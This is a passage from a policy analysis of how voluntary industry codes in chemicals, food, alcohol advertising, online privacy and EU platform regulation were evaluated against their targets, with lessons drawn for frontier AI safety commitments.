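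Anyone could check the target against the inventory. Releases fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50% goal a year early. The EPA (1999) attributes most of the drop to the roughly 1,300 companies that took part, whose releases fell by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% at companies that did not. Companies that missed their pledges could also be identified. Of the 779 companies whose pledges could be measured against a 1988 baseline, 186 missed them.

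It is much harder to say how much of the fall the programme caused. Its baseline was three years older than the programme, and releases had already dropped by 15% before the first invitations went out in March 1991. The EPA's totals are detailed enough for a rough difference-in-differences calculation:

| | Average fall per year, 1988–1990 | Average fall per year, 1990–1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
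| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | +3.8 points |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | +4.9 points |

The companies that later joined were already cutting their releases three times as fast as the others. After the code was launched, both groups sped up, the non-participants by slightly more, so on these figures joining made no difference.

Comparing chemicals instead of companies gives a more favourable result. Before the launch, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell at almost the same rate as those of the other chemicals in the inventory. Between 1990 and 1995 they fell by 47%, against 25% for the others. Part of this was due to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some on the EPA's list. But releases of the remaining targeted chemicals still fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 36% for chemicals outside the programme.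 Both comparisons can be right if something pushed both participants and non-participants to cut the targeted chemicals. That could have been the publicity around the programme or other regulation.

More careful studies also disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participants in the chemical industry cut their releases by more than non-participants, and *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also found faster cuts among participants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, looked only at companies that had joined. Among their 2,034 plants, those that had made their own commitment did no better than those that had left the commitment to the parent company. This design avoids comparing companies that join with companies that don't, but it would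 miss any benefit that joining brought to all of a company's plants. Twenty years after the launch, researchers could say exactly how far emissions had fallen and which companies had kept their pledges, but they still disagreed about whether the programme had any added effect.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

Evaluating Responsible Care took years and required a large comparison group and data that firms had to report by law. The first large study appeared in 2000, eleven years after the code began, and the main studies that corrected for self-selection appeared in 2013. Conditions for this research were unusually good, and King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

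Frontier AI has only a poor comparison group. For any given commitment, some developers have not signed, but so few companies are near the frontier that no statistical method could separate the effect of a promise from the companies' other differences. Self-selection is probably severe too, since the companies that sign at the White House are among the largest and most closely watched. Comparisons within a company, like those Vidovic and Khanna made with plants, are more promising. One could compare how a developer tests models a promise covers with how it tests other models, or compare its practice before and after it signed.

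Only some mandatory data exist for AI developers. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks from signatories and non-signatories alike, which gives outsiders some of the same information about both groups. But a framework is a plan, much like the management practices in Responsible Care, and each developer sets its own thresholds, so there is no common measure of risk comparable to pounds of emissions weighted by toxicity.

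The first joint promises are less than three and a half years old. If we waited a full decade to judge them, we would be judging in 2033 models that companies had replaced many times over. Even then, evidence on the worst harms might be missing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 serious accidents and only just found a significant effect, whereas the frontier commitments are meant to prevent catastrophes that should never happen even once.

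The chemical inventory began two years before Responsible Care, so researchers knew how firms had behaved before they promised anything. That advantage would be fairly easy to copy. To find out later whether the Joint Commitment changed its signatories' conduct, researchers would need to record now how each company tests and secures its models, before the new controls and audits are in place.

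## What happened when food and advertising codes were measured against their targets?

Responsible Care required chemical companies to keep cutting waste but didn't specify by how much. British governments gave food companies numerical targets with deadlines, first for salt and later for sugar, so anyone could check whether the companies had met them. Many advertising codes also contain numbers, but the industry usually decides what to count. Companies have reported very high compliance with these codes, while independent researchers have repeatedly found that children still saw a lot of the advertising the codes were meant to limit.

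### Salt targets with a regulator behind them

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, set out to cut average salt intake in Britain from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. Most of the salt in British diets comes from processed food, so the agency needed manufacturers to change their recipes. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. Companies did not have to take part, but the agency set the targets itself after consulting them, tracked salt levels in products and published the results. Ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if too few companies complied.

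The government measured salt intake through national surveys in which volunteers collected all their urine for 24 hours. This is more reliable than asking people about their diet because it doesn't depend on what they remember or admit.

Between 2004 and 2011 salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. People's salt intake fell by only 16%, according to Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, when the programme's headline target required a cut of 37%. Many public health researchers still regard the programme as a success because intake fell steadily for years. The fall can't all be credited to changes in recipes, because the agency also ran a publicity campaign, after which 43% of adults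 said they were trying to eat less salt, up from 34%.

### The Responsibility Deal

In 2011 a new government moved salt reduction into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership in which businesses and other organisations chose pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary promised that it would achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. Companies that took the salt pledge started with the agency's existing 2012 targets, but industry partners set the later ones. Each company reported its own progress once a year. Of the 21 people in the group that oversaw the deal, 16 represented major businesses, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew before the launch because they thought the deal put the industry's interests first.

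Laverty and colleagues (2019) estimated how the change affected salt intake using an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the measurements before an event and another to those after it, then compares the slopes. Up to 2010, men's intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year and women's by 0.12. From 2011, the annual fall was 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 for women. Using these trends in a computer simulation of the English population, the researchers estimated that the slower decline caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If nothing changed, they expected another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025.

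The evidence for the slowdown is stronger than the evidence for the number of extra cases, but it includes only two survey years after the change, 2011 and 2014. To estimate the extra cases, Laverty and colleagues assumed that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate without the deal. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes, a physiologist at University College London, called this assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist at King's College London, thought the estimated benefits of cutting salt were extraordinarily high for such a modest reduction. He also suggested that progress had stalled because many people find unsalted food unpalatable.

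If companies make the easy cuts first, the decline would have slowed under any policy. Laverty and colleagues allowed for this by rerunning the simulation with a decline that slowed over time. The estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 fell to 6,100, so the deal still looks harmful, but much less so. But companies had probably planned some recipe changes under the old scheme and carried them out after 2011, which would make the deal look better than it was.

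Later figures also suggest that the decline stopped. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites a fall of 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018. That is less than the 16% fall under the agency, which works out at about 1.5 grams, although the two figures may come from different methods.

Knai and colleagues looked at the companies instead of the public and asked whether the deal had made them do anything new. Each company had to submit a plan for keeping its pledges. Two researchers read each plan independently and judged whether its actions were a result of the deal, with a third settling any disagreement. The plans listed 312 actions:

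- 26% were probably a result of the deal
- 37% were possibly a result of it
- 37% had already happened or were already under way

Nearly half of the companies with a salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers judged that none was doing so because of the deal. The food pledges did better than the others. The share of actions that the deal probably brought about was 15% for exercise, 11% for alcohol and 7% for health at work.

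These judgements are based on documents that companies wrote without much guidance, and a company could have failed to mention that a plan was new. However, the researchers took the plans at face value, which tended to favour the deal. Interviews from the same evaluation also support the judgements, and one participant admitted that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the deal's food network, thought the results were good. She told just-food, a trade publication, that at least a third and possibly two-thirds of the pledges were new actions. The higher figure fits the results, because 26% and 37% make 63%, but the lower one is a little generous. She also argued that without the deal, companies might have stopped some work they had already begun. Knai and colleagues' method doesn't count this as an effect of the deal.

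Better records might have settled the disagreement between the deal's critics and its defenders. The companies' progress reports were patchy, and any report a company filed in 2014 overwrote its 2013 report. The form for the calorie pledge stated that companies "may wish" to compare their work with what they did before signing, but only one company did.

### A sugar target and a sugar tax

The next programme had a clear target. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the ten kinds of food that contribute most to children's sugar intake. It measured the average amount of sugar per 100 grams, weighted by sales so popular products counted for more. By 2020 the average had fallen by 3.5%, according to the government's final report, *Sugar reduction* (2022). In cafés, restaurants and takeaways it had fallen by 0.2% since 2017. Total sugar sold in these foods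 for eating at home rose by 7.1%, partly because people bought more food to eat at home early in the pandemic.

The programme left out soft drinks because the government was going to tax them. Since April 2018, manufacturers and importers have paid the Soft Drinks Industry Levy on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, at a higher rate from 8 grams. Between 2015 and 2020, the average sugar content of the drinks in question, including those below the tax threshold, fell from 3.8 grams to 2.1, or 46%. Sales of these drinks rose 21% by volume, while the total sugar in them fell 34%.

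The government also set voluntary targets for milk drinks and juices, which are exempt from the levy. The results for products sold in shops varied widely:

| Products | Policy | Target | Change in sugar content by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of food, overall | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% |
| Breakfast cereals | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −14.9% |
| Chocolate | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −0.9% |
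| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary | −20% by 2021 | −29.7% |
| Packaged yogurt drinks | Voluntary | −20% by 2021 | −7.1% |
| Blended juices | Voluntary | −5% by 2021 | −2.8% |
| Soft drinks | Levy | None | −46% |

The 13-fold difference doesn't show how much better a tax works than a promise, because the products are too different. A drinks company can replace sugar with water and a sweetener, whereas sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. The 46% figure also simply compares before and after, so it includes any change that would have happened without the levy. The averages reflect what people buy as well as what companies make. For example, the apparent 10.1% improvement in sweet spreads was largely due to people buying more peanut butter.

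The way companies changed their drinks is better evidence for the levy. The share of products with less than 5 grams of sugar, which escape the tax, rose from 48% to 81%. By 2020, the number of drinks at the sugar levels where the tax goes up had also dropped sharply. A general shift in taste towards less sweet drinks would give companies no reason to stop just short of a tax threshold.

Packaged milk drinks beat their target without a tax. According to the campaign group Sustain's *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed*, manufacturers had been warned that the levy would apply to these drinks if they missed the target. This suggests that a voluntary target can work if companies can meet it at a reasonable cost and expect a penalty for missing it. But the threat doesn't fully explain the result, because the government was also going to review the exemption for flavoured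 milk substitutes, such as soya drinks, and their sugar content fell by only 6.9%.

Technical difficulty doesn't explain everything either. Milkshakes sold in cafés and restaurants contained on average 12.7% more sugar in 2020 than in 2017, although a café can presumably make a less sweet milkshake about as easily as a factory can. The average is unweighted, so unpopular milkshakes count as much as popular ones.

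### What a dated number can settle

The causes behind these results are open to dispute, but the food companies clearly missed their target of cutting sugar by 20%. That failure is clear only because the target had a number, a date and a baseline. The Responsibility Deal's food pledges mostly had none of these.

Yet a missed target doesn't make anyone act. In its final report, the government still concluded that a voluntary programme "can deliver progress, change and innovation", which is true for breakfast cereals and yogurts. Milk drink companies had been told what would happen if they missed their target, while biscuit and chocolate makers faced no comparable threat. A target is more useful when the government says in advance what it will do if companies miss it.

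A programme can miss its target and still have an effect. The 2003 salt programme achieved less than half the cut it aimed for, but it was probably still worth having.

A company can also meet a target that was too easy. In October 2009, 16 large American food manufacturers formed the Healthy Weight Commitment. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* describes their later pledge to together sell a trillion fewer calories in the United States by 2012 than in 2007. As in the EPA's 33/50 programme, the baseline was older than the pledge, so any fall in calories sold between 2007 and the pledge counted towards the target.

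### Advertising food to children

Another problem with food advertising pledges is that they depend on definitions. A company typically promises to advertise only "healthier" products in "child-directed" media, and someone has to decide what both terms mean.

Pledges commonly define child-directed programmes by the share of children in the audience. A programme might count if at least 30% or 35% of its viewers are under 12 or 13. Such a pledge would cover a cartoon watched by 100,000 people, 60,000 of them children. It would not restrict the company's advertising during a talent show watched by six million people, including 900,000 children, because children make up only 15% of that audience, even though 15 times as many children are watching.

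How a code defines "healthier" matters just as much. In Canada, companies in the voluntary Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative drew up their own uniform nutrition criteria. *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested those criteria. An industry that writes its own criteria can set the sugar limit for cereals just above the level in its best-selling cereal, then truthfully report that every cereal it advertised to children counted as healthier.

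Definitions like these help to explain the findings of *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013), which reviewed the evidence on how much advertising for less healthy food children saw after governments and companies had introduced restrictions. Industry-sponsored reports showed very high adherence to the voluntary codes, but peer-reviewed studies showed that children in several countries were still seeing a lot of this advertising.

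Both sets of findings could be accurate. The industry's reports measure whether companies kept their pledges, using the definitions in the pledges, while the independent studies measure what children see, generally using someone else's definition of unhealthy food. A parent or a health minister would care mainly about what children see. If a pledge leaves out the programmes that most children watch, companies can comply with it fully while children see almost as much unhealthy food advertising as before.

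The independent evidence has its own weaknesses. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) found 44 studies of any policy that restricts food marketing to children, all observational and most of moderate quality. Researchers could not randomly assign children to live with or without a code, so it is easier to show that unhealthy advertising continued than to say how much there would have been without the pledges.

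### Alcohol codes

Alcohol companies have similar codes, and researchers have examined them more closely. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the American codes allow advertising wherever people below the drinking age make up no more than 28.4% of the audience, and that no independent body monitors or enforces them. About that share of Americans were under 21 in 2010, so an advertisement that reached every American equally would have complied.

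Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, reviewed 96 publications from around the world on what alcohol advertisements contain and who sees them. They found that young people's exposure had risen over time, even as companies complied better with audience thresholds.

Compliance can rise while young people see more advertisements, because the code limits the under-age share of each audience but not the number of advertisements. Suppose that brewers buy 1,000 advertising slots in a year, each with an audience of 100,000. The audience is 20% under age in 900 of the slots and 40% under age in the other 100, which break the code. Compliance is 90%, and young people see the advertisements 22 million times. If the brewers buy 1,500 slots of the same size the next year, all with an audience that is 20% under age, compliance rises to 100%, and young people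 see the advertisements 30 million times.

A frontier AI developer that sets its own risk thresholds could likewise report full compliance while the overall danger grew. A compliance rate isn't enough to judge any such code, because it doesn't include who wrote the definition or whether the definition tracks the harm.

The codes also restrict what advertisements may show. For example, they usually forbid suggesting that drinking leads to social or sexual success. Noel and colleagues found 19 studies that checked advertisements against a particular code, and all 19 found violations. Five of these reported violation rates of 100%, but they had deliberately picked suspicious advertisements. The studies that took random samples or looked at every advertisement are more informative. Their rates ranged from 12% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines.

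Such wide ranges show how much the results depend on the method and on who is judging. In one American study, the violation rate ranged from 60% to 100% depending on how the researchers calculated it. In another, researchers judged that 75% of advertisements went against the purpose of the rules on depicting alcohol. In 11% of them it was ambiguous whether people were drinking before doing something hazardous, so a company could argue that it had kept to the letter of the code. Researchers who studied television in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain could not calculate an exact violation rate because the rules were too vague. Vague wording protects companies from being found in breach, but it also prevents them from proving that they complied.

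Noel and colleagues conclude that the codes are not protecting young people as intended, which seems right for content and exposure. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* reaches a similar conclusion about online advertising, but warns that the evidence, though consistent, is very limited.

It is less clear whether the codes affect how much people drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, found two that considered the question. One found no evidence for or against self-regulation. The other drew a negative conclusion from a single study whose results did not support that conclusion. So there is good reason to say that the codes have failed to keep certain advertising away from young people, but not that they have led anyone to drink more.

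### The case for codes

The industry has some good arguments in reply, most importantly that companies took a lot of salt out of British food without a law. This shows that voluntary measures can work, but the programme depended on an independent agency that set the targets and ministers who threatened to legislate. When the industry took over the targets, progress slowed. The salt record therefore supports supervised voluntary action much more than it supports self-regulation.

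An industry complaints body can also act faster than a court. It can get a company to withdraw an advertisement without litigation, whereas a court might not reach a decision until long after a short campaign had ended. However, this relies on someone complaining, and it doesn't help people who have already seen the advertisement.

Codes can also cover things that legislators would take years to regulate or might never try to. Australia's alcohol code covers the names and packaging of drinks. The brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev has a code for marketing to college students, and the drinks company Diageo has one for digital content. It would be hard to write a law against suggesting that a drink will make someone popular without also banning harmless advertisements. Legal challenges can also overturn laws. Noel and colleagues note that Denmark and Finland had to give up bans on alcohol advertising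 because the bans were incompatible with European Union rules.

British food advertising supports the argument about slowness. The Responsibility Deal never produced a collective pledge on responsible promotion. In 2015 Jebb called voluntary progress on promotion "slow and inadequate" and said the industry could hardly complain if a government chose to regulate. Parliament passed restrictions in 2022 that were due to begin in January 2023, but they were postponed three times and took effect on January 5, 2026. Throughout that period, the voluntary codes were children's main protection on television and online, alongside some older restrictions on advertising during children's programmes.

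The new law avoids the problem of audience shares. Companies with at least 250 employees may not advertise less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m., whoever is watching, or pay to advertise it online at any time. The television rule now covers the Saturday evening talent show if it ends by nine. The government decides which products count as less healthy, using a list of 13 categories and a scoring system that weighs sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories against ingredients such as fibre and fruit.

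Even so, legal definitions can leave gaps, and companies can lobby over them as well as write their own. After food companies and advertisers objected that the law might restrict advertisements for brands as well as products, the government exempted brand advertising. A chocolate company can still show children its name and logo at any hour, as long as the advertisement doesn't show a specific product legally classed as less healthy.

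## How did governments judge the codes of websites and online platforms?

Public authorities judged the codes of websites and online platforms, usually within two or three years. Academics did most of the judging of food and advertising codes, often long after companies had made their promises. American authorities judged website privacy policies in the late 1990s, and the European Union later judged one code on hate speech and another on disinformation.

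### Privacy policies in the United States

In the 1990s no general American law required a website to tell visitors what it did with their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) preferred to let the industry regulate itself, because the internet was changing quickly. But it first set out what good practice would look like. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, a report by FTC staff, identified four principles that government studies and model codes had shared since 1973:

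- notice, which means telling people what data a site collects and how it uses them
- choice, which means letting people refuse uses beyond the one they gave the data for
- access, which means letting people see their data and correct mistakes
- security, which means taking reasonable steps to protect the data

In March 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 websites, including a sample of 674 that the FTC said represented all American commercial sites. In that sample, 92% collected personal data, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the 212 children's sites that staff examined, 89% collected personal data from children, and 1% obtained a parent's permission first.

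The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data straight away, and the president signed one four months later. It gave the industry more time on adults' data. In July 1998 the FTC's chairman told Congress that new government powers would be necessary unless the industry could show "broad-based and effective" self-regulation by the end of the year. *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (Pitofsky, 1998) also described the law the FTC had in mind, which would have required the four principles and exempted companies that followed government-approved industry guidelines. Companies therefore knew the criteria, the deadline and the likely consequence, but not how many sites had to comply, because the FTC never gave a number.

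The deadline slipped, and the next surveys took place in March 1999, when the industry paid Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, to carry them out. Of 361 busy sites, 66% disclosed at least one practice, but only 10% addressed all four principles. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999), in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, called this real progress but said much remained to be done. The FTC voted 3–1 to issue their report, and a majority recommended giving self-regulation more time.

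In early 2000 the FTC ran its own survey again. One group of staff searched each site and printed every privacy statement they found, and another group scored the statements against the four principles. They used a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. The figures for the principles cover only sites that collected data identifying a person:

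| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| A privacy policy | 62% | 97% |
| Notice | 55% | 89% |
| Choice | 50% | 67% |
| Access | 43% | 83% |
| Security | 55% | 74% |
| All four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| A privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

A privacy seal was a badge from a scheme such as TRUSTe, which set rules for its members and monitored whether they followed them. The FTC regarded these schemes as the industry's main means of enforcement, so the lack of a seal on 92% of the sites in the random sample counted heavily against self-regulation. In *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC concluded by three votes to two that the industry's efforts were not enough and asked Congress to make all four principles compulsory.

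### The dissent and the change of chairman

The two commissioners in the minority disagreed with the majority for different reasons. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* objected that the majority had not considered what a law would cost. Swindle also objected that the majority had compared its 20% with the 10% from 1999, although the new survey applied stricter definitions. On the closest comparison he could make, the figure had risen to 25% overall and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites. He added that the survey recorded what sites said about access and security but did not test whether they provided either.

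This last point is correct, but it could support either side. A site might protect its customers' data well without mentioning it, or promise protection it didn't provide. The survey's standard was also lenient in some ways, since a site got credit for a disclosure even if it displayed only "This is a secure order form".

Swindle's objection to the standard itself is harder to answer. The majority wanted a law partly because self-regulation could not ensure that the whole market would follow the best companies. By that standard, Swindle wrote, "no numbers can ever be high enough". The majority could reply that 20% was low by any reasonable standard, but the FTC had invited the objection by never saying what share would be enough. Supporters of a law could therefore cite the 20% of sites that addressed all four principles, while opponents could cite the 88% that disclosed something.

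Both sides also overstated the trend. The FTC's chart showed disclosure rising from 14% in 1998 to 66% and then 88%, and Swindle cited the same figures as evidence of progress. But the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites, while the later samples contained only busy sites, which were more likely to have a policy in any year. The FTC had warned in its own 1999 report against comparing the first two figures directly.

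Commissioner Thomas Leary dissented only in part. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), an FTC statement to the Senate, Leary argued that the survey measured "inputs" (how many sites had policies) and not "outputs" (how the policies affected consumers' confidence and behaviour). Leary still wanted a law, but one that required only clear notice and covered ordinary shops as well as websites. Four of the five commissioners therefore supported some kind of legislation, although the vote was 3–2.

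At a hearing three days after the report came out, most members of the responsible Senate committee appeared interested in at least a law on notice, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*, but they considered no specific proposal. A new president then took office and the FTC got a new chairman. In October 2001 the new chairman, Muris (2001), said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was too soon for a general law on online privacy and that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". He promised to increase the FTC's resources for privacy by 50%.

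Muris had some substantial reasons. Congress had recently required banks to send customers privacy notices, and banks had sent out a great many that few people could understand. Nobody had good figures on the costs and benefits of a law, and it seemed odd to regulate online bookshops but not those on the high street. These reasons didn't contradict the surveys, which Muris cited as evidence of success, saying that privacy notices had gone from 2% of sites to 62% in two years. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because the sample had changed. Government Technology reported that the two commissioners from the minority party opposed the reversal.

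Congress didn't pass the law the FTC had asked for in 2000, and by 2025 the United States still had no general federal privacy statute. The FTC had reasonably concluded, through a fairly careful process, that self-regulation had fallen short. But it could only recommend a law, and its new leadership could withdraw the recommendation without disputing the evidence.

If a company broke a policy it had voluntarily posted, the FTC could sue it for deceiving consumers, and the agency did so in several cases. However, the FTC generally could not make a company adopt a policy. A site that promised nothing therefore ran less legal risk than one that made a promise and broke it. The same problem could arise with any frontier AI promise that only consumer protection law can enforce.

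### The European code on hate speech

The European Commission, the EU's executive, tested its code on hate speech in a more practical way. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the code with the Commission in May 2016. Inciting violence or hatred against racial, ethnic or religious groups was already a crime under EU rules. The companies promised to review most valid reports of such content within 24 hours and remove it where necessary.

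The Commission checked the promise by having organisations across the EU report posts that they considered illegal under national law. For about six weeks at a time, they recorded how quickly the company responded to each report and whether it removed the post. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent 3,634 reports, according to the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). They sent about three-quarters of these through the channels open to any user and the rest through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations that a platform recognises as reliable. The companies didn't have to supply any of the main data, which made it harder for them to make themselves look good.

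Companies removed 28% of the reported content in the first round, whose results the Commission published in December 2016. The share rose to 59% in spring 2017, 70% by January 2018 and about 72% in 2019, then fell to 71% in 2020 and 62.5% in 2021. It was 63.6% in 2022. The share of reports that companies reviewed within 24 hours also rose and then fell, from 40% in the first round to 90% in 2020 and 64% in 2022.

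The European Commission's *Progress on combating hate speech online through the EU Code of conduct* (2019) called a removal rate of about 70% satisfactory, because the line between illegal and protected speech isn't always easy to draw. That is sensible, since a 100% rate would probably mean that companies were deleting whatever anyone reported. But the code had no target for removals, and officials decided what was satisfactory after seeing the results. The code did have a target for speed, which was to review more than half of reports within a day. This target was so low that in 2022 the Commission could accurately report that every company met it, even though the average share of reports reviewed within a day had fallen by 17 percentage points in a year.

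### What removal rates leave out

A removal rate is the share of reported posts that a company deletes, so it depends on the judgement of the people who report them. In 2022 Facebook removed 69.1% of the posts reported to it and disagreed with the organisations that reported them about 15.5%, which it thought broke neither its rules nor the law. If Facebook was right about all of those and left them up, it removed 69.1 of every 84.5 posts that deserved removal, or about 82%. If the organisations were right, the rate is still 69.1%. The Commission's factsheet doesn't show who was right.

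The rise in removals could also have several causes. *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* (Bukovská, 2019), a working paper by a senior director at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, suggests three. Companies may have changed how they moderate content, the organisations may have learned what companies would remove, or companies may have accepted more reports during the exercise to show goodwill. Only the first would mean that the code had changed how companies treated everyone's reports.

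In the 2022 results, companies' removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for content reported by trusted flaggers than for content reported through ordinary channels, nearly double the gap in 2021. This gives some reason to worry about favouritism but doesn't prove it, because the two groups of reports may have differed in quality. An overall average that includes trusted flaggers still probably overstates how often companies remove content reported by ordinary users.

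Bukovská objects mainly that the Commission measured success by how much companies deleted and how fast. The code made companies decide whether speech was legal, as courts do, and gave people no right to appeal if a company wrongly deleted their posts. A company that removed every reported post, legal or not, would have scored 100%. Mistakes appear to have been common. Facebook told the Commission that in the first three months of 2019 it received 1.1 million appeals over content it had acted on as hate speech, and that it restored 130,000 items. Roughly one appeal in eight succeeded, although the figures aren't limited to the Commission's exercise or to Europe.

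Bukovská also questions how voluntary the code was, because the Commission had threatened legislation. Even after good results, the responsible commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned that companies would "face regulatory actions on many fronts" if they didn't play fair, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of illegal hate content online by internet giants*. The threat may help explain why companies cooperated, as a similar threat probably did with salt in Britain. Such threats also mean that a government can use a nominally voluntary code to restrict speech without passing a law that a court could review. Two digital rights groups, EDRi and Access Now, walked out of the discussions on the code, complaining of a lack of transparency.

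Finally, a removal rate doesn't measure how much hate speech people see, as the Commission acknowledged. If a platform deletes 70 of 100 reported posts, there could be 1,000 more illegal posts that nobody reported, or 100,000. The Commission's best evidence on this was a study of about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter, whose hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400. Moderation may have contributed, but if the researchers chose these people because they were unusually active in 2016, many would probably have posted less later anyway.

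The European Commission judged the code's early years a success and never had to decide whether the code had failed. In January 2025, it brought a revised version into the framework of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

### The European code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. The code's 15 commitments covered advertising, political advertisements, fake accounts, tools for users and access to data for researchers. Each company chose which commitments applied to its services.

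The Sounding Board, a group of media representatives, academics and campaigners, advised on the draft Code of Practice on Disinformation. Before the companies signed, the board said the draft contained "no clear and meaningful commitments" and that its objectives were not measurable, according to Bird & Bird's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Two years later, officials reached a similar conclusion.

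The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) drew on companies' reports on their own conduct, a study by consultants, a report on the 2019 European elections and a review by ERGA, the group of national media regulators. Facebook, for instance, reported that it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. This was a worldwide total, so officials could not tell how many of the accounts had targeted Europeans. They also could not tell whether anyone had seen the accounts' posts. A high number could mean that Facebook was very effective at finding fake accounts, that it was under heavy attack, or both.

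Companies also reported blocking hundreds of thousands of advertisements and accounts, but often for breaking general rules against misleading commercial claims, which have little to do with political disinformation. They acted against "imposter" websites that hid their identity, but it was unclear whether they had done anything about sites that spread falsehoods under their own names. Campaigners reported that advertising on those sites continued as before.

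The code also lacked common definitions and common indicators for comparing the companies' policies. Companies disagreed about what counted as an "issue-based" advertisement, meaning one about a subject such as health or the economy, so they labelled different advertisements. On Facebook, the label showing who had paid for a political advertisement disappeared when a user shared the advertisement.

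Independent researchers might have filled these gaps, and the code was supposed to give them access to platforms' data. Both ERGA and the consultants concluded that it had not done so. Twitter had published an archive of more than 30 million tweets from state-backed campaigns, but companies generally decided which researchers got which data. The Commission's staff reported that European researchers shared the opinion that access was still "episodic and arbitrary". Data access was thus one of the promises that companies kept least well, although it would have made the others verifiable.

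The code's coverage was also incomplete. Regulators complained that TikTok, WhatsApp and Messenger were missing, according to Agence Europe's *New ERGA report points out significant weaknesses in Code of Practice*. TikTok had joined by the time the Commission published its assessment.

However, the code did lead the main platforms to create their first public libraries of political advertisements in the EU, before the 2019 European elections. Anyone could look up roughly how much a party had spent and which age groups it had targeted. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020), an evaluation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, also found that the code had prompted progress in specific areas. In the European Commission's *Study for the assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), the consultants advised keeping the code and strengthening it. The European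 Audiovisual Observatory reported that the media regulators went further and suggested backing the code with legislation.

### From voluntary code to Digital Services Act

The EU followed both pieces of advice. In June 2022, 34 organisations signed a stronger code with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, including more detailed reporting for individual countries. The Digital Services Act came into force that November. It obliges platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public health and other matters, and to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

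Some companies retreated as the code became more demanding. Twitter, under its new owner Elon Musk, left in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube, as the code envisaged, because it considered them unsuitable for its services. The next month the Commission approved the code's conversion into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and the conversion took effect in July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments. Following the code can also help a company show that it has met its legal duty to reduce risks.

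Twitter, by then called X, was still subject to the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's blue ticks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its library of advertisements was inadequate and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Five years earlier, officials had identified the last two problems among the weaknesses of the voluntary code. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were giving researchers inadequate access. American officials attacked the fine on X as censorship. None of its three grounds concerned which opinions users may express, although the act's wider duty to reduce risks does raise that question.

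### How the verdicts compare

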